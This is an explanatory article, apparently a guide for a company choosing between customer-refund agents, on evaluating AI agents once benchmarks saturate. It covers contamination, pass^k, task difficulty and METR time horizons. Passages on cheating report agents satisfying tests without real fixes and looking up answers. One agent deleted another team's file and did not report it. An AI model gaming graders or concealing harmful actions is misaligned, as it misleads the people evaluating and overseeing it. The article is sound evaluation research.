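OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the task didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning which version of the software had introduced that setting. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns on every task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the wording for some tasks.

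GPT-5 had the answers during this questioning and might have revealed them, so a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks. The experiment shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it can't show how many passes depended on that. OpenAI did find signs that models were more likely to succeed on tasks they had seen.

An agent can also find the answer during the test, in a web search or a file left in the environment. CAISI treats this as a separate problem because it can happen even when the tasks are newer than the model. It is also easier to detect, since the search appears in the transcript. The refund company wrote its own tasks and hasn't published them, so the candidates are unlikely to have trained on them. Keeping some tasks hidden is the usual way to preserve that advantage.

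### Candidates that cheat at different rates

Models differ greatly in how often they take shortcuts, so false passes can inflate some candidates' scores more than others'. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

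The maker's name is only a rough guide to a model's rate. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, but Google's models ranged from 62.8% down to 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. With only 25 scenarios, small gaps mean little, such as the one between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol at 1.1%. The rates don't predict how many false passes a model will have on another suite, but a buyer can use them to decide whose passes to read first.

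Gray Swan also counts behavior other than fooling a grader. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. A refund agent that closes tickets without paying the refunds would be similar.

Successful cheating was much rarer when CAISI searched its own evaluation records in 2025. On 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, five of o4-mini's passes satisfied the tests without properly fixing the problem, and in two of o3's passes the model had looked up a newer version of the code. CAISI found no such passes for GPT-5. Attempts were much more common than successes, and the reviewer may have missed some cases. Even so, five tasks are one percentage point of the score, which is more than the gap between many leading models.

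The rate of cheating depends heavily on what the agents can access and what the instructions forbid. Kouremetis and colleagues found cheating in 37.1% of passes when they gave no rule against it, 14.7% with a plain rule, and 5.9% with a strict warning that cheating would count as failure. CAISI discovered that some of its instructions did not forbid models from looking up solutions. It has since rewritten them and now runs its coding tests without internet access.

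Once an audit finds cheating, the team has to decide how to score it. METR (2026) normally counts cheated runs as failures. It estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheated runs as failures gave 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400, according to R&D World. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

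Counting cheated passes as failures is reasonable if the question is what the agent did. It can badly underestimate what the agent is able to do, because a model that looks up an answer might have solved the puzzle without it. The four tied models in the cybersecurity study show how much this matters:

| Model | All passes, no rule | Clean passes, no rule | Clean passes, plain rule | Clean passes, strict rule |
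|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 | 16 |

Opus 4.8 came last of the four models when the researchers discounted its cheated passes, but first when they reran it with a strict rule against looking up answers. Under that rule, the four scored within three puzzles of each other, a gap that could be due to chance. They may have been about equally good at the puzzles and differed mainly in how readily they looked up answers when nobody had told them not to.

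A team that finds many false passes should remove the shortcut that allowed them, tell the models the rule, and retest every candidate before comparing their abilities. It should also keep the first results, because real customers will create situations that no rule covers, and a company may reasonably prefer a model that behaved well without being told to.

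## Getting more information from the tasks already in the suite

The audit put C below the passing mark, but A and B are still nearly tied, passing 59 and 60 of the 60 tasks. A costs $0.08 a ticket and B costs $0.10. The company has already paid to write and check these tasks, so it should see what else it can learn from them before writing more.

### Consistency over repeated trials

Two measures summarise repeated trials of the same task. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. They are equal when k is 1, but as k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where only one of several proposed solutions has to work, and pass^k for agents whose customers expect a good result every time.

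The company runs each of the 60 tasks eight times on both A and B. B passes 475 of its 480 trials, or 99%, and A passes 466, or 97%. If every task were equally hard, B would pass all eight trials on 92% of tasks (0.99 to the power of 8) and A on 78%, a gap of 14 percentage points instead of 2.

This magnifies the gap without adding any evidence, because the uncertainty grows too. If the tasks were equally hard, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.9 points for the single-trial pass rate and about 6 points for pass^8, so the gap is a little over two standard errors either way. The extra trials do add evidence, because with only one trial per task, the same 2-point gap would be less than one standard error.

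But the tasks aren't equally hard. A's 14 failures all came from two tasks, both about orders paid partly with a gift card. A failed one of them in all eight trials and the other in six. B failed five different tasks once each. A therefore passed all eight trials on 58 tasks (97%) and B on only 55 (92%), even though B succeeded more often overall.

The same success rate can produce very different values of pass^8:

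| How a 97% candidate fails | pass^8 |
|---|---|
| 3% of the time on every task | 78% |
| 30% of the time on a tenth of the tasks, never on the rest | 91% |
| Always on 3% of the tasks, never on the rest | 97% |

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves the general rule: for a given average success rate, hidden differences of this kind raise pass^k and lower pass@k.

Real agents' failures are heavily concentrated in particular tasks. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of trials. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would almost never have passed a task all 20 times, but it did so on 47.5% of them. Kimi-K3 was 9 percentage points behind it on single trials and 30 points behind on pass^20, the share of tasks passed in all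 20 trials. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth of the 14 off-the-shelf models on single trials but second on pass^20. On one group of multi-stage analytical tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra passed as many tasks in all three trials (pass^3) as in at least one (pass@3), so it must have passed each of those tasks either three times or not at all.

Teams should therefore calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain. If c of n trials succeeded, the unbiased estimate for one task is the share of all possible sets of k trials that contain no failure:

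pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. With seven successes in eight trials and k = 4, the estimate is 35/70, or 50%. Raising 7/8 to the fourth power gives 59%, but that method overestimates on average.

Clustering also weakens the evidence about new tickets, because each candidate's 480 trials cover only 60 tasks. Accounting for clustering raises the standard error of the difference between A and B from 0.9 points to about 2.1, which is larger than the difference itself.

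The evidence for A's lead in consistency is no stronger. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies McNemar's test to the tasks that an agent solves every time. On seven tasks, only one of the two agents succeeds every time, A on five and B on two. If they were equally consistent, chance would produce a split at least that uneven 45% of the time.

A's higher pass^8 also isn't enough reason to choose it, because each customer's ticket gets one trial and the expected cost therefore depends on the single-trial rate. At the rates seen so far, mistakes would cost about 35 cents a ticket with A and 12.5 cents with B. The clustering of A's failures helps only if the company can tell which tickets A will mishandle. If it sends gift-card orders to its staff at $3 each, and those orders are as common in real traffic as in the suite, A's total cost, including its price, would fall to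 about 18 cents a ticket, compared with 22.5 cents for B. B's failures are harder to anticipate because they are scattered.

That calculation depends on just two tasks, though, and A's clean record on the other 58 doesn't rule out other failures.

### Reworded tasks

Customers describe the same problem in different ways, but repeating a task word for word doesn't test different wordings. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues' strictest measure accounts for variation in both wording and repeated tries by multiplying the pass^4 values for a question's four versions. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on this measure.

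Failures clustered here too, since a 97% success rate on equally hard questions would give only about 61%. On average across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed in all six trials, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. Among the top 12 models, most question families with any failure had failures on only one of the four versions, so a suite with one wording per task could easily have missed them.

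The study didn't test whether the models are less reliable than people. People who tried the original questions got 90.8% right, with one attempt each and no variants. If someone had that success rate on each of four versions, and their mistakes were independent, they would get all four right only 68% of the time.

The drop may also be smaller for an agent that works only with text. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and on text-only questions the nine best models scored 83% to 97% on the strictest measure.

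The refund company could reword each task three or four ways, changing the names, the phrasing and the order of the details. It would have to check that the original correct outcome is still correct for each version. Kelly and colleagues dropped 115 of their 251 remaining question families for faults such as ambiguous wording, wrong answers and variants that changed the task.

### Other measures of reliability

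Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries and developed twelve measures in four groups:

| Property | How to measure it | What it could reveal about a refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeat each task and compare the outcomes, actions and resources used | The same ticket gets a refund one day and a refusal the next |
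| Robustness | Reword requests, make tools fail or change data formats, then divide the new pass rate by the original one | The agent gives up when the order database times out |
| Predictability | Ask the agent how confident it is and compare the answer with the result | The agent is just as sure of its wrong refunds as of its right ones |
| Safety | Count broken rules and grade how serious each one is | The agent skips the identity check |

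One measure of how consistent an agent's outcomes are is the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of trials that succeed. The value for a task is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes it half the time. An agent that fails every trial therefore gets a perfect score, so the measure is useful only alongside the pass rate.

The researchers tested 15 models on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, excluding airline tasks with known errors. Across two years of model releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy. Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well, but varied in how well they handled rewording. On the airline tasks, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. The study used only one scaffold per benchmark, and a model judged the violations, so another setup might produce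 different results.

Reliability matters most when nobody checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works unsupervised. They also leave safety out of their overall score, because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic mistake. The refund company should likewise count refunds sent to the wrong person separately from its overall score.

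### Cost and speed

To compare costs, a team should divide everything it spent, including on failed trials and retries, by the number of tasks completed correctly. For speed, it should record the times of the slowest 5% of trials as well as the typical time, because some customers may wait ten minutes even when the average is fast.

Models also need testing at different levels of reasoning effort. Gemini 4 Neon scored 86.8% on *Humanity's First Exam* at low effort, using an average of 787 reasoning tokens, and 85.8% at very high effort, using 9,852. GPT-6.2 Astra's score fell from 92.4% to 74.3% when its effort was reduced. A team that tests a model at its highest setting and deploys it at a cheaper one may get quite different performance from what it measured. Makers count tokens differently, so comparisons between their models should use dollars.

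Cost should decide the choice only when the saving outweighs the remaining uncertainty about quality. The refund company can't choose on cost yet, because it still doesn't know whether A or B makes fewer costly mistakes. Speed matters more if customers are waiting in a chat than if they expect an email the next day.

### Graded quality and side-by-side comparison

Two replies can pass even if one explains the refund clearly and the other confuses the customer. A team can grade each quality of a reply, such as clarity, on a scale of, say, 1 to 5, with a written description and an example for each level. It can then set a minimum score for each quality or combine the scores into a weighted total. Descript, a company whose agent edits videos, grades whether the agent avoided breaking anything, did what the user asked, and did it well. A model does the grading using criteria the product team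 wrote, and people periodically check the results.

Comparing two replies is often easier than scoring each one. In a *blind side-by-side comparison*, a judge sees both candidates' replies to the same ticket, unlabelled and in random order, and picks the better one or declares a tie. If the judge is a model, the team should show it each pair in both orders and count only the preferences that don't change. The team should also try a judge from another maker, since Kelly and colleagues warn that a grader might subtly favour models from its own maker.

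With 60 tickets and no ties, one candidate needs 39 wins for the preference to be significant at the usual 5% level. The refund company should compare only pairs in which both agents handled the money correctly. Otherwise, a warm message about a refund the agent never issued could win. Preferences should count heavily when the product is mostly writing, but for refunds they should only decide between agents that handle the money equally well.

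### Kinds of failure

Models with equal pass rates can fail in ways that cost very different amounts. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same overall (66.5% and 65.4%). But GPT-5.4 led by 18 points on travel bookings, and Opus 5 led by 12 on a consulting firm's IT and HR requests. A travel company that looked only at the overall scores would have missed GPT-5.4's lead on bookings.

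The two models also failed in different ways. Wrong updates, in which the agent succeeded in changing a record but made the wrong change, were the main problem in 2.0% of Opus 5's failures and 8.3% of GPT-5.4's. These were about 0.7% of all trials for Opus 5 and 2.9% for GPT-5.4. The classification gave each failure only one label, so the real numbers of wrong updates could be higher.

A team can sort its own failures in the same way and estimate what each kind costs. If an agent gets stuck and hands a ticket to a person, it may cost the refund company $3, but if it refunds a stranger, the company loses the money and still owes the customer. When the costs differ this much, the company should compare the expected cost of failures instead of the pass rates. But A and B have only 19 failures between them, so the company can look for patterns but can't estimate how common each kind is.

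### What CORE-Bench still revealed after saturation

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to keep learning from a saturated suite. It studies CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 tasks in which an agent gets the code and data from a published paper and has to reproduce a result.

The researchers first audited the tasks. They used a model to flag suspicious transcripts, then read those and every failed transcript themselves. They found 15 tasks with errors, such as wrong answer keys, and 20 with shortcuts, such as a file of old results that let an agent read the answer without running the code. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these problems. After removing or repairing the faulty tasks and adding ten new ones, the researchers had a suite of 39.

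After the correction, the top five agents were still statistically indistinguishable. The best passed all 39 tasks, and several others passed 38. The researchers then tried 19 tasks drawn mostly from other disciplines, including physics, engineering and economics, to see whether the agents had become good only at the original fields. The top agents again scored close to 100%. That is encouraging, but even a perfect score on 19 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of 83%.

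The leading agents did differ in cost. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at high effort both passed 38 tasks, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. A buyer with many papers to reproduce could use this result to save a lot of money, even though the test no longer ranked the agents by accuracy.

The researchers also ran five agents five more times each. The more accurate agents were more consistent, although five agents are too few to establish a rule. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and none could reliably tell its successes from its failures. A company that sent low-confidence cases to its staff would often have sent the wrong ones.

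Changing the scaffold often mattered more than changing the model. GPT-5.4 at medium effort passed 95% of the tasks in a scaffold called Codex CLI and 51% in one called CORE-Agent. But the only perfect score came from Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent. No scaffold was best for every model, so a buyer needs to test the combination of model and scaffold it will use.

Runs with equal scores also failed in different ways. Opus 4.5 passed 82% of the 39 tasks in each of two scaffolds, CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but it passed 12 of the tasks in only one of them. In CORE-Agent, agents most often calculated the wrong quantity, while in OpenCode they more often ran out of time or couldn't install the software they needed. Across all the scaffolds, agents that repaired the original code succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that rewrote it. The gap was nearly the same on the 26 tasks where agents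 tried both approaches, so differences in task difficulty alone probably don't explain it.

The researchers also ran a small randomized study of whether an agent helps people reproduce results from papers. Five people tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, in 25 sessions with an agent and 25 without. Working without the agent took 2.11 times as long. The true difference may be larger, because five of the sessions without an agent hit the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with one did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent did all the work after a person started it.

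All five participants were authors of the study, and they knew when they were using the agent, so their expectations could have affected the result. The study measured time and had no independent way to check whether the reproductions were correct. It also compared working with one agent to working without any, so a team choosing between two agents would have to randomly assign people to one or the other.

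### Whether to retire a saturated suite

Nadgir and colleagues object to what they call "retire-and-replace", the habit of dropping a benchmark once its accuracy scores stop separating the top models. They accept that this may suit developers competing on accuracy, but consider it inadequate for people who need to know how well an agent does a real job.

One argument for retiring a suite is that more trials of easy tasks can't show which model would cope better with hard ones. Qodo nearly overlooked a better model for that reason. Working on an old suite also takes time away from building a new one. And measuring more things produces more false positives. If a team compared two identical candidates on twelve independent measures, it would have a 46% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level.

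The case for keeping the suite is that the work is the same even though models have improved at it. Customers still send in cracked kettles, and the company still cares what each refund costs and how often refunds go wrong. The old tasks have already been audited, while new ones have undiscovered faults, as OpenAI found when it replaced SWE-bench Verified. With the same tasks, a team can also see whether a new model is cheaper or more consistent than last year's.

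A researcher tracking the limits of what AI can do will learn little more from a saturated suite. A buyer has more reason to keep it, provided that the tasks resemble the real work and the team decides in advance which measures would change its choice. CORE-Bench, for example, showed a 60% difference in cost but couldn't show which of the leading agents was best at reproducing research.

The refund company should keep its 60 tasks, but it also needs new ones. Only two of the 60 involve gift cards, and running those two another hundred times wouldn't show how A handles store credit, split payments or an expired card.

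## Making the tasks harder

The refund company now has to decide how hard its new tasks should be. If they are too easy, A and B will both pass them, and if they are too hard, both will fail. Either way, the company won't learn which is better.

### How hard the tasks should be

Exam designers have a standard way to work this out. The *Rasch model*, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, puts the test-taker's ability and the task's difficulty on the same scale:

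P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model's chance of passing a task depends only on the gap between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model passes half the time. It passes 73% of the time when its ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 95% when it is three units above. Pass rates rise slowly near the top, so a model that already passes 95% of tasks can improve a great deal and gain only a few percentage points.

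By this formula, a candidate that passes 98% of tasks is 0.95 units more able than one that passes 95%, and telling them apart takes about 585 tasks per model. On tasks 3.4 units harder, the same two candidates would pass 62% and 38%. The gap in their scores would grow from 3 points to about 23, and detecting it would take about 69 tasks per model. For candidates at 98.5% and 98%, the number of tasks needed would fall from about 10,800 to about 730.

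In statistics, the *information* in a trial is how much we can learn about ability from its result. In the Rasch model, it equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability of passing, so it is greatest when p is 50%.

| Pass rate | Information per trial | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100% |
| 30% or 70% | 0.21 | 84% |
| 20% or 80% | 0.16 | 64% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 36% |
| 95% | 0.048 | 19% |
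| 98% | 0.020 | 8% |

The standard error of an ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Sixty tasks that a model passes 98% of the time give a standard error of 0.92 units, which is almost as large as the gap between the 98% and 95% candidates. The standard error falls to 0.26 if the model passes each of the sixty tasks 50% of the time.

A pass rate anywhere from 30% to 70% works nearly as well as 50%. A team that wants its suite to last should start lower, at perhaps 20%. Models have to gain 2.8 units of ability to go from 20% to 80%, twice as much as to go from 50% to 80%.

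The target applies to individual tasks as well as to the average. If every candidate always passes the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest, the suite can average 50% but doesn't distinguish between them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a partial example. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

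All of this assumes that the harder tasks measure the same ability as the old ones. In the Rasch model, the hardest task for one candidate is also the hardest for every other. The refund company's results don't fit that pattern, because B had no trouble with the two gift-card tasks that A kept failing. If the company wrote 69 new gift-card tasks, B might win easily, but the company would still know little about how the two compare on other difficult tickets. The new tasks should cover several kinds of problem, and the company should check whether the same ones are hard for both candidates.

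### Choosing different tasks for different models

A team with a large pool of tasks can give each model the ones that reveal the most about it. Computer-based school exams have done this for decades by following each correct answer with a harder question.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, adapted the method to language models. They used a relative of the Rasch model that also gives each task a discriminating power, a:

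P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

information = a² × p(1 − p)

A task with a low value of *a* does a poor job of separating strong models from weak ones. In the study, many such tasks had wrong answer keys, so a low value is also a good reason to audit a task.

One adaptive testing method uses the results of 102 models to estimate how difficult each question in six public benchmarks is and how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones. To test a new model, a program repeatedly picks the question that would be most informative given the current estimate of the model's ability, then updates the estimate from the answer, until it reaches a set number of questions. Researchers tried this on snapshots saved during the training of six other models. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the adaptive method gave more valid and less noisy results than random selection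 with fifty times as many questions. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same method to six safety benchmarks and reports that a small number of well-chosen questions recovers most of the ranking of models.

Adaptive selection doesn't help when the suite is too easy, though. If B passes everything, the program will keep picking the hardest task left until none remain. Adaptive selection also needs earlier results from many models, which the refund company doesn't have. And if A and B attempt different tasks, the company can't compare them task by task. A small team can get much of the same saving by sorting its tasks into a few levels of difficulty and running few trials on any level that every candidate passes.

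### Ways to raise the difficulty

The easiest way to make a task harder is to combine rules that models handle well one at a time. An agent that applies each of five rules correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, will get all five right only 77% of the time. The most common flaw in these combined tasks is that the rules conflict and the policy includes no order of priority, so the "correct" answer depends on the task writer's preference.

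Another way to make a task harder is to leave out information or include conflicting facts. For example, a customer writes that a parcel never came, but the carrier's record shows a delivery. The right response may be to ask a question, check another record or hand the ticket to a person. These tasks are flawed when the missing fact isn't available anywhere and the grader rewards a lucky guess, as on some SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Either the agent must be able to find the fact, or the correct outcome must be to hand the ticket over.

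A program can also generate variants of a task, for example by adding items, discounts and payment methods to an order and calculating the right refund for each variant. That makes difficulty easy to adjust, but one mistake in the program can put a wrong answer in every variant. Variants of one task also add less information than unrelated tasks.

These methods keep the familiar format in which a model reads text and a program checks its answer. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that the traditional version of this format is obsolete for reasoning tests. In that version, the tasks used only text, the answers were easy to grade, an expert could finish in a few hours, and experts did better than AI. Epoch AI recommends giving up at least one of these four features, and accepts that the resulting tests will take more time and money.

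Giving up the time limit means writing longer tasks. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, an agent rebuilds a program using its documentation and a copy it can run, but not its source code. The same setup works for programs of ten lines or, in principle, tens of millions. In early trials, models rebuilt a program of about 16,000 lines, which Tom Adamczewski guesses would take an engineer several weeks. They did not fully rebuild the hardest programs, which had roughly 100,000 lines.

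A task can be longer without being harder. METR regards 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on them separately. In a properly long task, later steps depend on earlier ones, as when each repair to a program exposes another fault. MirrorCode has a different limitation. Its agents can always compare their work with the original program, so success there doesn't show that an agent can handle a long job with vague instructions.

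Pictures, sound and physical objects also make tasks harder. Epoch AI's staff gave models photographs of the labelled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, along with the assembly manual, and asked them to identify the step in which each part first appears. The best model scored around 40%, while informal trials suggested that people can do the task in well under half an hour. Such a test may measure how well a model interprets images when the job depends on something else, so the refund company should use photographs only if its customers send them.

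Only experts can judge the results of many important kinds of work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions. Epoch AI suggests using other established judging processes, such as those for law review submissions, short-story contests and research paper prizes. But expert time is expensive, so these tests tend to be small. Experts also often disagree, so a team should have at least two of them grade the same work without seeing each other's marks.

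Finally, a team can use problems that no human has solved. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems collects unsolved maths problems whose solutions a program can check. Because no solution is known, a failure may mean that the model isn't good enough or that the problem can't be solved. If most models score zero, the scores also do little to show which model is best. Optimisation tasks, such as making a numerical program run faster, avoid both difficulties, because every model gets a score and the scores can keep rising after they pass the human record.

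Harder tasks help a buyer only if they are hard in the same ways as the job, so trick questions are a poor choice. For example, some models told people to walk to a nearby carwash to get their car cleaned. Epoch AI suspects that such mistakes matter little in practice, because agents would often catch them while doing a larger task. The refund company has better sources of hard tasks, including tickets that its staff passed to a supervisor, refunds that someone later reversed, and complaints that customers reopened.

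Greg Burnham of Epoch AI recommends trying a hard example by hand before building the rest of a suite. If an ordinary coding agent can already do it, the team finds out after an afternoon of work instead of six months.

### A hard refund task

The refund company bases its first hard task on a ticket that an employee passed to a supervisor. A customer bought a kettle for $60 and a toaster for $40, and got $10 off for spending at least $100. The customer paid $50 with a gift card and $40 with a credit card. The kettle arrived cracked. The customer asks for $60 back on a new credit card, writing that the old one "is dead".

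The company's policy has four relevant rules:

1. A return that brings an order below $100 cancels the discount, unless the item was faulty.
2. The refund for an item is its price minus its share of the discount.
3. Refunds go first to the credit card, up to the amount charged to it, and then to the gift card.
4. The agent must never send money to a card that didn't pay for the order. It can refund an expired card if the account is still open. If the account is closed, a person has to handle that part of the refund.

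The kettle cost 60% of the order's full price, so its share of the discount is $6 and the refund is $54. If the agent asks about the old card, the simulated customer says that it has expired but the account is still open. The reference solution is therefore $40 to the old card, $14 to the gift card and nothing to the new card.

None of these steps is difficult alone, but an agent that gets each of the four rules right 85% of the time would get all four right only 52% of the time if its errors were independent. The wrong answers also show how the agent went wrong. An agent that refunds $60 has forgotten the discount, and one that refunds $50 has cancelled it by subtracting the toaster's full $40 price from the $90 paid.

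An agent can pass the first draft of the task without understanding the problem, by ignoring the remark about the dead card and refunding it anyway. The company therefore writes a second version in which the account is closed, and the agent should put $14 on the gift card and refer the remaining $40 to a person. The company counts the pair as one task, which an agent passes only if it gets both versions right.

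The task is solvable, since an employee who hasn't seen the reference solution gets both versions right in 12 minutes by working from the policy. The agent that the company gave up on last year succeeds in two of eight attempts.

The company also needs to know how many of its tickets are this hard. Suppose B scores 23 points higher than A on hard tickets and the same on the rest. B costs 2 cents more per ticket, and each mishandled ticket costs $12, so B is the better buy if more than about 0.7% of tickets are hard. The company can estimate that share by sorting a few thousand old tickets, but not from the suite, because it chose the suite's tasks for their difficulty.

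### The bias from keeping what a model fails

The obvious way to build a hard suite is to draft many tasks, run a strong model on them and keep the ones it fails. This biases the suite against that model and also selects for broken tasks.

Suppose a team drafts 1,000 tasks and 40 of them are broken, so that no correct solution can pass. Two equally good models, A and B, each fail a tenth of the 960 sound tasks. If the team keeps only the tasks that A fails, the suite will have 96 sound tasks and all 40 broken ones, raising the share of broken tasks from 4% to 29%. If B's failures are unrelated to A's, B will pass about 86 of the 136 tasks and A will pass none.

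The bias is usually smaller than this, because a task that is hard for one model tends to be hard for others. But the build-up of broken tasks is a real problem, as OpenAI found when it examined the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 often failed.

Running the selected tasks again removes the part of the bias that comes from luck. If A failed the 96 sound tasks by chance, it will pass about 86 of them the second time and match B. A team should therefore never count the trials it used to choose the tasks. But if A failed because of a lasting weakness, such as its trouble with gift cards, it will fail again.

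To deal with lasting weaknesses, a team should use models outside the comparison to select tasks. The refund company could use last year's agent and two or three models that it doesn't plan to buy. The models should come from different makers, because an older version of B probably shares some of B's weaknesses. A task that some of these models pass and others fail is a good choice, and a genuine pass also shows that the task is solvable. If they all fail, the company should keep the task only if the grader accepts a reference solution.

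### How METR extended its suite

METR's time-horizon tests show how quickly models can catch up with a harder suite. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR measures their difficulty by the time a skilled person needs. For each model, METR fits this curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the human time for a task and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is close to the Rasch model, with log h as ability and log t as difficulty. The extra term, β, describes how steeply a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

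In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Most of the removals and revisions dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that were easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, although METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. The upper limit of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

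The improvement lasted only weeks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes even the larger suite as "nearly saturated". Aigazine reported that METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, with an interval from six hours to nearly 98. METR then corrected an error in its curve fitting, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

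None of the tasks took a person more than 30 hours, so the upper half of that interval covers lengths METR had never tested. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite.

### Criticism of time horizons

When a model passes nearly every task in a suite, its estimated time horizon depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine even though its results had improved. The real results included a few failures on very easy tasks, which made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses the 50% success rate at a longer task length.

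A handful of tasks can affect a model's estimated horizon as much as the choice of curve. When METR excluded the roughly 15% of tasks that were public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to about seven hours, mainly because the model had done very well on four public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can matter. *How to game the METR plot* makes a similar criticism of an earlier result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks lasting two to four hours, most of which came from cybersecurity contests.

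The time a task takes a human is also an imprecise measure of its difficulty. METR calculates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest estimates are likely to be too high, which inflates the time horizons of the best models.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) question whether longer tasks are always harder for AI. They fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results on held-out data better than METR's method. They don't dispute that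 horizons have grown exponentially.

The trend in time horizons seems more reliable than any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Forecasters can tolerate such an error if it affects every model equally, because the growth rate stays the same. A buyer choosing between two models with similar horizons should give the difference little weight.

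Other critics object to the kind of task. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's results with internal data on work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. Because these are extrapolations, the gap doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. METR itself says its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work.

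### The harder tasks of November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented METR's next set of results in November. METR had added tasks that take a person far longer than those in the earlier suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is well above METR's earlier 16-hour limit. The difficulty of the new tasks is still uncertain, because most of their human completion times are estimates.

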